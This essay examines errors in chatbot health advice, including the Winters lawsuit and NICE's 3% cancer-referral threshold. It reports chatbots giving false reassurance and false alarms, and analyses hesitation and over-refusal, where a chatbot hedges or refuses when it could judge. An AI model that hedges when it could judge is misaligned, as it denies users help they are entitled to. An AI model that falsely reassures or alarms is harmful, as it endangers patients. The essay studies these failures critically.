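# False Alarms, False Reassurance and Hesitation in AI Health Advice: Errors, Trust and Deployment

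## What can go wrong when someone asks a chatbot about symptoms

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose programs that answer typed questions in ordinary prose. More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health or wellness, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, which announced a version that can draw on a user's medical records and fitness data. OpenAI describes that version as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". But someone with a new symptom usually wants to know what is causing it and whether to get it looked at, and a chatbot will often answer. The answer can be wrong in several ways, and the errors don't all harm the same people.

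In July 2026, the technology journalist Amanda Caswell wrote in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT told me I was pregnant. It was dead wrong* that she had asked ChatGPT whether hormonal shifts could explain her irregular cycles, night sweats, mood swings and exhaustion. ChatGPT replied that she was likely in her first trimester. Her husband had had a vasectomy, and she was in perimenopause, the years of hormonal change before periods stop. She knew at once that the answer was wrong, so it did her little harm. She points out that someone younger or more anxious might have spent a day worrying or gone for tests they didn't need.

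Pregnancy was reasonable to consider, since irregular cycles and exhaustion fit it and a home test is cheap. But calling it likely was a mistake, because perimenopause fits all four symptoms at least as well.

Caswell's chatbot got a diagnosis wrong. Diagnosis identifies what is wrong with someone, while triage decides how soon and where they need care, and a chatbot can get one right and the other wrong. The BBC's *Should you really trust health advice from an AI chatbot?* (2026) includes an interview with Abi, a woman from Manchester who slipped on a hike and hit her back on a rock. The pressure in her back was spreading to her stomach. ChatGPT told her that she had punctured an organ and should go to A&E, the emergency department, straight away. She sat there for three hours, the pain eased, and she went home.

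The diagnosis was almost certainly wrong, but the triage is harder to fault. Many doctors would want to examine someone that day after a hard blow to the back with pain spreading to the abdomen, and nobody on the hillside could have known that the pain would ease. It is fairer to judge advice by what the person had reported when they asked than by the outcome.

Some chatbot answers list possible causes without saying whether or how soon the person needs care. Mayo Clinic's *Can you trust AI for health advice?* gives the example of a tired person who asks what causes fatigue and gets a list: stress, anemia, thyroid issues, depression, chronic illness, cancer. All of these can cause fatigue, but the list leaves the person a little scared and still unsure whether to book an appointment.

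### Three kinds of error

A false alarm is advice that suggests serious illness or urgent care when the case calls for neither. *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) describes one from ChatGPT Health. The columnist connected ten years of watch data, asked for a simple score for his heart health, and received an F. His doctor disagreed, saying his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a test to disprove the grade. Much of the grade was based on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise, and independent researchers have found that those estimates are 13% too low on average. When he repeated the question, the grade varied between an F and a B, though OpenAI said it could not replicate the variation. If the variation was real, the same man could have been alarmed or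 reassured depending on when he asked.

In a crueller kind of false alarm, a chatbot wrongly told patients they had six to 12 months to live, according to a cancer doctor quoted in HealthDay's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Can Give Misleading Health Advice* (2026).

False reassurance, the opposite mistake, is advice that misses a serious illness or understates how urgent it is. Quartz (2026) reported that Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over months of advice from ChatGPT-4o, an older model. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), the chatbot told him that his dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure were not yet serious, and that he should stay in his recliner until he had had at least 8 to 10 more episodes. A couple of weeks later he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. Long immobility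 raises the risk of clots, so if the complaint is accurate, the advice may have contributed to the embolism as well as delaying his care.

Hesitation means hedging, deferring or waiting instead of giving a judgement that the information supports. It is easy to overlook because a hesitant answer contains nothing false.

A chatbot that asks a question isn't hesitating if the reply could change its advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' triage, treats messages with too little information as a separate case. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats asking as part of safe triage. It describes a 41-year-old woman who reports a headache that began the day before. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds, that it was the worst of her life, or that it started as she lifted a suitcase. Those details suggest a subarachnoid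 haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The model in the example asks no questions, offers tension headache and migraine as likely explanations, and assigns her to routine follow-up, which is false reassurance.

In a stress test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations, researchers reduced the patient's history from complete to 20% complete. The share of cases in which the models' responses indicated that a decision was not yet possible rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. The models were answering too soon, which is worse in triage than asking one unnecessary question.

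One invented message can draw all three errors. A 58-year-old man writes that for a month he has been going to the toilet more often than usual, that he has seen blood in his stool twice this week, and that he otherwise feels well. A sound answer would tell him to book an appointment with his doctor in the next few days. It would explain that these symptoms need tests even though most people who have them turn out not to have cancer, and it would say that heavy bleeding, faintness or severe pain should send him to hospital at once. He might instead get one of these:

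- "This looks like bowel cancer. Go to the emergency department tonight." (False alarm.)
- "This is almost certainly piles. Eat more fibre and see how things are in a couple of months." (False reassurance.)
- "Changes like these have many possible causes, some minor and some serious, and I can't assess your situation." (Hesitation.)

The second answer is bad advice, even though piles are common and the diagnosis may be right. Nothing in the message rules out cancer, and two months is a long time to wait if he has it. The third answer leaves him no closer to knowing what to do.

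Researchers use many other names for these errors. Many studies test an adviser on vignettes, which are written patient cases, and compare its advice with a reference standard set by doctors. Advice that is more urgent than the standard is called over-triage, and advice that is less urgent is called under-triage. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) uses "overburden" for unnecessary escalation and "harm" for care that an adviser wrongly recommends or withholds.

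The word "over-cautious", which many writers use for over-triage, is confusing. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, which tested the Babylon symptom-checking system, had a judge set a range of advice that was neither unsafe nor "overly cautious". *The Triage Capability of Laypersons* calls ordinary people "overcautious" when deciding whether they need care at all, although the same people missed a considerable share of emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) discusses over-triage alongside over-refusal, the tendency of safety-trained chatbots to refuse harmless requests.

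From here on, over-caution means hesitation, not over-triage. A chatbot that sends the man to the emergency department tonight has made a firm judgement, though too urgent a one, while a chatbot that hesitates declines to assess him. Making a chatbot less alarmist would not by itself stop it from hedging.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 people describe the same vague symptom to a chatbot, and 10 of them have cancer. The chatbot flags 9 of those 10 for urgent investigation. It also flags 99 of the other 990.

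| | Have cancer | Do not have cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

This table gives four measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the adviser flags, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the adviser flags, here 99 out of 990, or 10%. The base rate is the share of everyone asking who has the condition, here 1%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, here 9 out of 108, or about 8%.

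That last number surprises people. The chatbot catches nine cancers in ten, and yet someone it flags has roughly a 92% chance of not having cancer. The reason is the base rate. Healthy people outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate among the healthy swamps the correct alarms. As a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

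With the numbers above, the share of alarms that are correct is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083. If the same chatbot is used by 1,000 people of whom 10% have cancer, it flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are not, so half its alarms are correct. A success rate measured on hospital patients is therefore a poor guide to how often an alarm will be correct for the general public.

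The alarms are still informative even though only 8% of them are correct. A flag raises a person's estimated risk from 1% to about 8%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.1%. Many of the 99 false positives in the table may have had symptoms that justified a test, in which case the advice they got was sound. Whether an 8% risk is enough to act on depends on the threshold doctors set for investigating.

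A developer can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. Suppose the chatbot flags more readily and catches all 10 cancers, but also flags 30% of the healthy, or 297 people. It finds one more cancer than before and raises 198 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 198 times as bad as a false alarm. A person's cost ratio is how many times worse than a false alarm they judge a miss to be, and a system's operating point is the particular trade-off it makes between the two errors. The cost ratio can't be calculated. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) says the right trade-off depends on the priorities of whoever is deciding. For bleeds in the brain, Sivanathan and colleagues judge a miss to be orders of magnitude worse than an unnecessary scan.

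Real chatbots seem to differ in how they balance missed emergencies against over-triage. Among the 15 in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, those that missed fewer emergencies leaned more towards over-triage.

A single accuracy score doesn't show any of this. The first chatbot in the example is right about 900 people out of 1,000. A program that told everyone not to worry would miss every cancer but still be right about 990 people.

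*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. Physicians rated 2024 models' answers to 212 everyday health questions and judged about 76% valid. The figure is also weak because one physician rated each answer and the questions came from a competition with a prize for the most harmful reply. But even an accurate figure would not show whether the remaining answers frightened healthy people or reassured sick ones. That requires an error profile, which gives the rate of each kind of error separately for each type of case.

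User surveys also leave it unclear how often reassurance is false. Among women with gynaecological problems who had asked an AI platform for advice, 24% felt reassured that they needn't worry and 28% felt encouraged to see a doctor, according to The Eve Appeal's *ChatGPT missing gynaecological cancers when asked about ‘red-flag’ symptoms*, but we don't know which of them were ill.

The table has no column for hesitation. If the chatbot says it can't assess 200 of the 1,000, counting those replies as flags raises both the sensitivity and the false positive rate, while counting them as clearances lowers both. It is safest to give them their own column.

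### When "see a doctor" is the wrong answer

"See a doctor" seems like a safe reply to almost any message. It is the right reply for the man with blood in his stool, provided it says how soon he should go. ChatGPT also once gave Abi a sound referral, when she thought she had a urinary tract infection. It recommended a pharmacist, whom she could easily get to, and she got an antibiotic after a consultation.

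Telling a healthy adult with a three-day-old cold to see a doctor is over-triage, a mild false alarm. The same advice may be false reassurance for someone with crushing chest pain, because it suggests an appointment next week when the person needs an ambulance now. It is hesitation when a user asks whether aching legs are normal after a first run in months, gives enough detail for an answer, and gets only "please consult a healthcare professional". Because the wording is nearly identical in all three cases, users often can't tell whether the chatbot has found a reason for concern or is just avoiding the question.

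Access to a doctor also matters. According to the BBC article, getting to see a GP, a family doctor in Britain, can feel impossible. Suppose the 58-year-old can't get an appointment for five weeks, or lives a day's travel from a clinic that charges a week's wages. He needs tests just as urgently, but if the chatbot only tells him to see a doctor, he still has to decide whether to spend the money, whether to press for an earlier appointment, and what change in his symptoms would mean he must go that night. His message contains enough information for a chatbot to help with each of these decisions, so a reply that stops at the referral is a hesitation, though it might be enough for a man with a GP nearby. False alarms also cost more when care is distant or expensive, since he loses the fare and the wages whether or not he is ill.

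## Asking a chatbot because a doctor is hard to reach

A minority of Americans who ask a chatbot about their health give poor access to a doctor as a major reason. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Of those users, 65% gave wanting a quick answer as a major reason, and 41% gave wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, which is a triage question. Cost was a major reason for 19%, and having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment was a major reason for 18%. KFF asked about lacking a provider and being unable to get an appointment in a single question, so the poll has no separate figure for waiting times.

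Users' reasons varied widely by age and income. Among users under 30, 38% cited the lack of a provider or an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% cited cost. The poll reached only 458 users, so these subgroups are small, but gaps this wide are unlikely to be noise. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report an even wider gap by income from a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 32% of those earning under $24,000 had done so because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

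The share of users who cite cost depends on how the question is worded. Across all incomes, 14% of Gallup's recent users were unable to pay for a visit, while about three in ten did not want to pay, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). Someone who would rather not pay can still see a doctor if the chatbot alarms them enough.

People who use chatbots for health advice are also better off than average. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center in June and found that graduates and upper-income adults were more likely than others to use chatbots for this purpose. Poorer people who do ask are more likely to have few alternatives, but an error rate averaged over all users mostly describes people who can get a second opinion fairly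 easily.

Patients interviewed for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* described turning to a chatbot when symptoms worried them but were, in one participant's words, "not serious enough to go to the hospital". They also turned to AI because of distance, long waits and difficulty getting time off work, or because symptoms came on at night.

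### Questions asked at night

Usage logs show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft AI analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with the company's chatbot, Copilot, from January 2026. Nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions, and questions about symptoms became more common in the evening and at night. About one in seven of the symptom and condition questions were about someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. A person asking for someone else may not know when the pain started or how bad it is, which makes triage harder.

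Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* found a similar pattern among US ChatGPT users who had agreed to share their conversations. About one conversation in ten was mainly about health, rising to about one in eight around 5 and 6 am. This may be because clinics are closed or because people have more time to worry at night, and the logs don't show how much each contributes.

OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, defined as 8am to 5pm. This is weaker evidence of unmet need than it sounds. If clinics open only on weekdays, they are open for 45 of the 168 hours in a week, so 73% of questions asked at random times would fall outside clinic hours. The figure is still some evidence, because most people are asleep for part of the time clinics are closed. But the Copilot and Rutgers analyses are more useful because they compare health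 questions with other subjects, or symptom questions with other health questions, hour by hour.

### Where the "40 million" comes from

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare on a given day. News reports often cite this figure but disagree about which people it counts. The figure includes people comparing insurance plans and disputing bills, so the number describing symptoms must be smaller.

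Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) correctly reported on 5 January that the figure was global. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* later placed all 40 million in the United States, perhaps because most of OpenAI's document is about American patients. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* also described them as US adults, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* described them as daily users of ChatGPT Health. They cannot have been users of ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI announced it on 7 January, two days after Axios published the figure, and launched it to US adults generally only on 23 July.

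The mistake can distort estimates of harm. Multiplying an error rate measured on ChatGPT Health by 40 million would give a large but invalid count of daily mistakes, because those 40 million people were using ordinary ChatGPT and many of them had no symptom to ask about. The audience has grown since then. By July OpenAI was reporting more than 300 million people a week, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技.

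### What people do with the answer

Few people seem to check the health information they get from chatbots. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used a chatbot for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked its answers, and 30 had followed its advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. The sample is tiny and chatbots have changed a lot since the survey, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

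More recent polls cover visits to a doctor. In the KFF poll, 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The rest include people who got better on their own and people who should have seen a doctor, but the poll results don't separate the two groups. About 21% of all adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up, roughly twice the share among older people.

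Gallup asked recent users whether AI-generated health information had led them to skip a healthcare visit in the last 30 days that they "otherwise would have" made (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Raynes and Maese report that 14% said yes, and they project this to 14 million US adults. That projection looks too high, because the same survey found that a quarter of adults had ever used AI for health information, and 14% of a quarter of US adults is a little over 9 million. More people may have counted themselves as recent users once they thought of the AI summaries that appear above search results. Either number is large, yet only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of what AI told them, so people evidently don't need much confidence in an answer to act on it.

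Some of those skipped visits were surely unnecessary, and skipping them saved time and money. In other cases, the chatbot may have falsely reassured the patient. Surveying patients can't separate the two, because patients usually don't know whether they needed the visit.

AI advice also leads some people to see a doctor. In *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of health consumers in Saudi Arabia, 22.3% had postponed a visit because AI reassured them and 25.3% had sought care because AI recommended it. These effects don't necessarily cancel out, even though the percentages are close. If people who needed care stayed home while others went unnecessarily, clinics would be just as busy but patients would be worse off. About two-thirds of those who answered a question about their doctor's opinion had not told a doctor or other professional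 that they used AI, so the professional had little chance to correct a mistake.

### Where care is scarce

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examines real ChatGPT conversations from four countries in the Global South, where doctors are more often out of reach than in Saudi Arabia. Between 33% and 48% of exchanges about symptoms, conditions and care were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general health information. In every country, more than half of users had received at least one high-risk response. Newer ChatGPT models were no safer. The risk label applies to the exchange, though, and bad advice causes harm only if someone follows it.

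The best-documented case of what happened after the advice is a single family's, and OpenAI chose it for publication. Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco, asked ChatGPT about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. The family had thought the cause was fatigue. ChatGPT warned that it could be a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and possibly a stroke. Her mother immediately measured her blood pressure, the reading supported the warning, and she sought admission to hospital. According to OpenAI, she has since recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye.

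A company's success story can't show how often such alarms are right, and this was an easy case because sudden loss of vision is always an emergency. But the story does show how an alarm given from a distance can work well. The mother could test the warning at home within minutes, before anyone spent money on a journey. If the reading had been normal, she would still have needed an urgent examination, because a normal reading doesn't rule out a stroke. For many less dangerous alarms, though, a cheap home check could spare someone the trip.

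Rural Americans have a milder version of the problem. OpenAI counted more than 580,000 healthcare messages a week from US locations over 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. The count shows demand but doesn't measure whether the senders got to a hospital when they needed one.

### The same alarm in two places

Suppose the 58-year-old man who has seen blood in his stool receives the alarmist answer, that this looks like bowel cancer and he should go to the emergency department tonight. Suppose also that he only has piles, though nobody can know that without tests.

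If he lives in a city with a hospital nearby and tests available this week, he spends a miserable night in a waiting room. A doctor finds nothing urgent and arranges a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. By Friday he knows that he doesn't have cancer. He has lost a night's sleep and been frightened for a few days, and a busy department has spent time on him that could have gone to someone else. He did need the test, so the advice was wrong mainly in treating it as an emergency and cancer as nearly certain.

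The same man might instead live in a village a day's bus ride from the hospital, where the fare, the fee and lost earnings come to ten days' wages. He borrows the money and goes. The doctor on duty tells him that it isn't an emergency and that the next available colonoscopy is in three months. He goes home in debt, believing he has cancer, and has to find the fare again for the test. If he can't, the false alarm has also kept him from getting the test he needed all along.

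A missed cancer is also worse in the village, because he has fewer chances to recover from the chatbot's mistake. Suppose he has cancer, and the chatbot tells him the bleeding is almost certainly from piles and advises him to wait a couple of months. In the city, he might see a doctor anyway, because a visit costs little and the bleeding bothers him. If he waits and the bleeding continues, he can have a test within days of changing his mind. In the village, the reassurance removes his reason to spend ten days' wages, and when he changes his mind, he still has to wait three months for a test.

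If a chatbot told the villager only to see a doctor, he would have to weigh the cost of the trip alone. Advice to phone the hospital and book the test before travelling would help him more, because he could then make one journey instead of two. A chatbot can respond to such barriers only if it is told about them, and the researchers who tested ChatGPT Health in 2026 included some in their cases.

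An alarm is worth less when a hospital visit costs more. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with a vague symptom, 108 received an alarm and 9 of those had cancer, so 12 people must go to hospital for each cancer found. The table gives a rough estimate of the combined cost of those visits, assuming that each costs half a day's wages in the city and ten days' wages in the village. It also includes a much weaker alarm for comparison.

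| How often the alarm is correct | City: wages spent per cancer found | Village: wages spent per cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 6 days | 120 days |
| 1 in 120 | 60 days | 1,200 days |

Finding a cancer early is worth far more than 120 days' wages to almost anyone, so the stronger alarm justifies the journey even from the village, as long as treatment is available. The weaker alarm is harder to defend there because finding one cancer would take about four years of work, spread over 120 households. In the city, many people would accept the weaker alarm without much thought.

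These calculations assume that everyone who gets an alarm acts on it. If only a third of the villagers can raise the money, the chatbot's 9 correct alarms lead to 3 diagnoses. Its sensitivity is still 90%, but only 3 of the 10 people with cancer have benefited.

False alarms and missed cancers both do more harm in the village, so poor access alone doesn't determine whether a chatbot there should be quicker or slower to raise an alarm. It does make it more valuable to reduce both errors at once, by asking another question or suggesting a cheap check before the expensive journey. Access is a problem outside remote villages too. TechTarget gives the average wait for an appointment in the United States as around 31 days, so someone warned of possible cancer may worry for a month before seeing a doctor.

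### Is imperfect advice better than none?

The case for offering chatbots to people without a doctor depends on what they would do otherwise. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the study that found serious failings in ChatGPT Health, still told Healthcare Brew (2026) that "the need for these tools is real", given how limited access to care is. *Generative artificial intelligence–assisted medical self-care and associated factors among undergraduate students*, a study from Ethiopia, reports that people in many developing countries treat most illness by medicating themselves because professional care is poor or hard to reach. A chatbot that often gives sound advice could be a real improvement on guessing at the pharmacy counter. If it misses a serious illness, it also does less additional harm to someone who was never going to see a doctor. Santoso's family, for example, had already blamed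 fatigue, so bad advice from a chatbot would probably have added little false reassurance.

I find this persuasive for some people and not for others.

The argument is strong for someone who would otherwise have stayed at home or bought pills at random. It is much weaker for someone who would have found the money to travel to a doctor, because the chatbot might replace that visit. *Solidarity or Segregation?* warns that a fluent, sympathetic chatbot could persuade people with little access to care that it can stand in for a professional. The article presents this risk as plausible but not yet fully established, though the visits that Gallup's respondents skipped suggest it isn't far-fetched. Chatbots can also do harm that staying at home would not. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* cites a study with simulated patients in similar settings that found frequent harmful advice about medication.

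The existing evidence can't settle the matter. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, found that studies of symptom assessment mostly measured what people intended to do and rarely observed whether they followed the advice or sought care. An Oxford trial compared chatbots with people's usual sources, but it used written scenarios, so participants didn't face real obstacles to getting care, such as paying for a bus.

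A better test would take place where doctors are scarce. Researchers could offer a chatbot to people in some randomly chosen villages. People in the other villages would keep their usual sources of advice or get a nurse's telephone number, which is the alternative a health ministry might fund. The researchers would follow everyone for several months, recording who travelled for care, what it cost them, which medicines they took and how long serious illnesses went undiagnosed. They would also have to check for illness among people who stayed at home, or they would not find the missed cases.

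Such a trial would need to be large. If 1% of participants have the serious illness, 10,000 people yield about 100 cases, or 50 in each group. Suppose 25 of the 50 without a chatbot get a diagnosis within three months. The chatbot would have to raise that to about 38 for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and the increase would have to be larger still if people in the same village tend to behave alike. Recruiting people with a symptom that more often signals serious illness would reduce the number of participants needed. As a cheaper first step, the companies that hold the logs could ask consenting users a month later whether they saw a doctor and what the doctor found.

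## Urgent cancer referral in England: the price of a false alarm and the price of waiting

*Suspected cancer* (2015, last updated April 2026), the guideline English doctors use for urgent cancer referrals, is based on an explicit risk threshold. The guideline, usually called NG12, comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for the health service. NICE generally recommends an urgent referral if a symptom means cancer in at least 3% of the people who take it to a GP. At exactly 3%, that sends about 32 people without cancer for tests for each person who has it.

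Those 32 people are false alarms only in the statistical sense, since each had a symptom worth investigating.

Under the criteria, someone aged 40 or over who coughs up blood for no known reason should get an urgent referral for lung cancer, and someone of any age who has trouble swallowing should get one for cancer of the oesophagus or stomach. Unexplained tiredness alone justifies an urgent chest X-ray for lung cancer only in people aged 40 or over who have smoked.

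The 58-year-old man with blood in his stool meets two of the criteria for suspected bowel cancer, because he is over 50 with rectal bleeding and his bowel habit has changed. An English GP would normally offer him a faecal immunochemical test, which measures blood in a stool sample, and use the result to decide whether to refer him.

### Where the 3% came from

The National Collaborating Centre for Cancer's *Suspected cancer* (2015), the full version of the guideline, explains how the development group chose the 3% threshold. The group wanted more people with cancer to get a quick diagnosis, and it made patients' views central to the decision. A lower threshold would speed up more diagnoses but expose more people to anxiety and the side effects of tests. The group had no strong economic studies to guide the choice. Many reports could estimate the cost of extra tests, but the benefit of an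 earlier diagnosis was much less clear. The group settled on 3% because members agreed that this would not overwhelm clinics or greatly increase the harm from unnecessary investigation.

According to NICE, the previous guideline had no single threshold. Its recommendations implied a wide range of risks, few of them below 5%. However, later articles, such as *Trends and variation in urgent referrals for suspected cancer 2009/2010–2019/2020*, often describe the change as a cut from 5% to 3%.

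The group recommended action for children and young people at risks well below 3%, without naming a figure, because a cured child gains more years of life than a cured adult. It also didn't apply the 3% threshold to tests that a GP can order directly, such as a chest X-ray or a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), which can be raised in prostate cancer.

The group assessed vague symptoms differently. Fatigue, for example, can accompany many cancers without strongly indicating any one of them, so the group added up the highest reported risk of each cancer for patients with fatigue. It re-examined any symptom whose total reached 2%, because it expected gaps in the research to make the totals too low.

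NICE still uses the 3% figure. In 2026 it narrowed its recommendation on unexplained weight loss to people aged 60 and over who have lost more than 5% of their weight within six months, after finding that at least 3% of such patients had cancer. That finding came from a single study, which NICE considered well conducted, but it rated the evidence as low certainty.

### How many urgent referrals turn out to be cancer

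About 6% of urgent referrals lead to a cancer diagnosis, according to Cancer Research UK's *Variation in performance on the Faster Diagnosis Pathway* (2025). In NHS England's more recent *FDS Activity and Performance by End Reason and Suspected Tumour, November 2025* (2026), 16,689 of the 269,143 people who got an answer that month, or 6.2%, had cancer. That count includes some people referred by screening programmes and some with breast symptoms that didn't suggest cancer.

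The average is above 3% because 3% is meant to be the lowest risk that qualifies. Many patients have symptoms that are much more worrying. The share also varies a lot with the cancer that doctors suspected:

| Suspected cancer | People given an answer | Share with cancer | People cleared for each cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urological, except testicular | 21,413 | 18.2% | 4 or 5 |
| Lung | 5,043 | 17.7% | 4 or 5 |
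| Breast | 47,687 | 7.5% | 12 |
| Skin | 61,539 | 5.6% | 17 |
| Lower gastrointestinal | 45,094 | 4.0% | 24 |
| Head and neck | 25,083 | 3.2% | 30 |
| Gynaecological | 25,377 | 2.7% | 36 |

The gynaecological figure is below the supposed minimum, even though it is an average. This may be partly because GPs refer people who don't meet the criteria, and because the research behind some criteria overestimated the risk. Hormone replacement therapy (HRT) may also contribute. HRT prescriptions in England rose by 47% in 2022/23, and the treatment can cause unexpected bleeding that looks like a warning sign of womb cancer. NICE looked for studies of how often such bleeding means cancer in people on HRT and found none.

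NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Times, June 2026* (2026) reports an average of 280,449 referrals a month over the previous year, or nearly 3.4 million in total. If 6.2% of them lead to a cancer diagnosis, about 3.2 million a year don't.

These figures don't count the people with cancer whom GPs failed to refer. Researchers therefore also track the detection rate, the share of newly treated cancers that came through urgent referral. This is the system's closest measure of sensitivity, while the 6% is a positive predictive value. Referring more people will usually raise the detection rate and lower the positive predictive value.

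### The threshold formula

Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, worked out in the 1970s how likely a disease must be before a doctor should act. Their model compares acting with not acting for a patient who may or may not be ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give each of the four possible outcomes a value:

- U1: the patient is ill and the doctor acts.
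- U2: the patient is well and the doctor acts.
- U3: the patient is ill and the doctor does not act.
- U4: the patient is well and the doctor does not act.

If p is the probability that the patient is ill, the average value of each choice is:

acting = p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

not acting = p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Acting is better when the first total is larger than the second. Moving the terms for the ill patient to one side and those for the well patient to the other gives:

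p × (U1 − U3) > (1 − p) × (U4 − U2)

The difference U1 − U3 is what an ill patient gains when the doctor acts. Call it B, for benefit. The difference U4 − U2 is what a well patient loses when the doctor acts. Call it H, for harm. The condition becomes p × B > (1 − p) × H, and solving for p gives the threshold:

act when p > H ÷ (H + B)

If missing an illness and raising a false alarm were equally bad, B would equal H and the doctor should act when the chance of illness is above 50%. The more B exceeds H, the lower the threshold. A threshold of p implies that B ÷ H equals (1 − p) ÷ p, so a threshold of 3% implies a ratio of 0.97 ÷ 0.03, or about 32.

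| Threshold | Implied ratio of benefit to harm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 3% | 32 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |

B ÷ H is the cost ratio. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with a vague symptom, 8% of the chatbot's alarms were correct, well above the English threshold of 3%. Making the chatbot more sensitive found one more cancer but caused 198 more false alarms. The extra people it flagged had an average risk of 0.5%, so the change would not meet the threshold.

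B is what a patient with cancer gains from being diagnosed sooner. It is easy to overestimate because most people with cancer whom a GP doesn't refer today are still diagnosed later, so B is less than the whole value of curing the cancer. Suppose an earlier diagnosis gives an extra year of healthy life on average. A 3% threshold then makes sense if a false alarm is about as bad as losing 11 days of healthy life. If the gain is only a month, the false alarm has to be no worse than losing about a day.

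Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) argue in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* that the ratio can help even when nobody can put numbers on B and H. They describe a healthy 40-year-old woman who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms of infection. Her chance of developing symptoms is about 6%, so antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They judge that it wouldn't be, since the bacteria are unlikely to cause a kidney infection and antibiotics can cause adverse reactions, and recommend watchful waiting. If she instead had a 6% risk of cancer, she would be referred to hospital in England. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, use the same formula to examine whether language models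 follow a stated cost ratio.

The formula also shows why an English threshold may not suit a village that is a day's bus ride from a hospital. If the journey made a false alarm five times as harmful and left the benefit, B, unchanged, the threshold would rise from 3% to about 13%. If treatment were also unavailable, B would shrink and the threshold would rise further.

### Why 3% need not mean a ratio of 32

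NICE's development group never estimated B or H, so the threshold doesn't show that NICE thinks a missed cancer is 32 times as bad as a false alarm. In its replies to comments on the guideline, NICE described the threshold as consensus-based and pragmatic. Committee members considered what clinics could cope with as well as what patients stood to gain, and limited capacity can justify a higher threshold than a patient's interests alone would.

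A calculation would also probably give different thresholds for different cancers. The group considered but rejected a different threshold for cancers with a poor prognosis, because for many of them it found no evidence that earlier detection would help. Under the formula, a smaller benefit calls for a higher threshold. Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, argue that thresholds should vary with the costs and harms of the tests. A cheap, harmless test could justify a threshold below 3%, while an endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera into the body, could justify a higher one.

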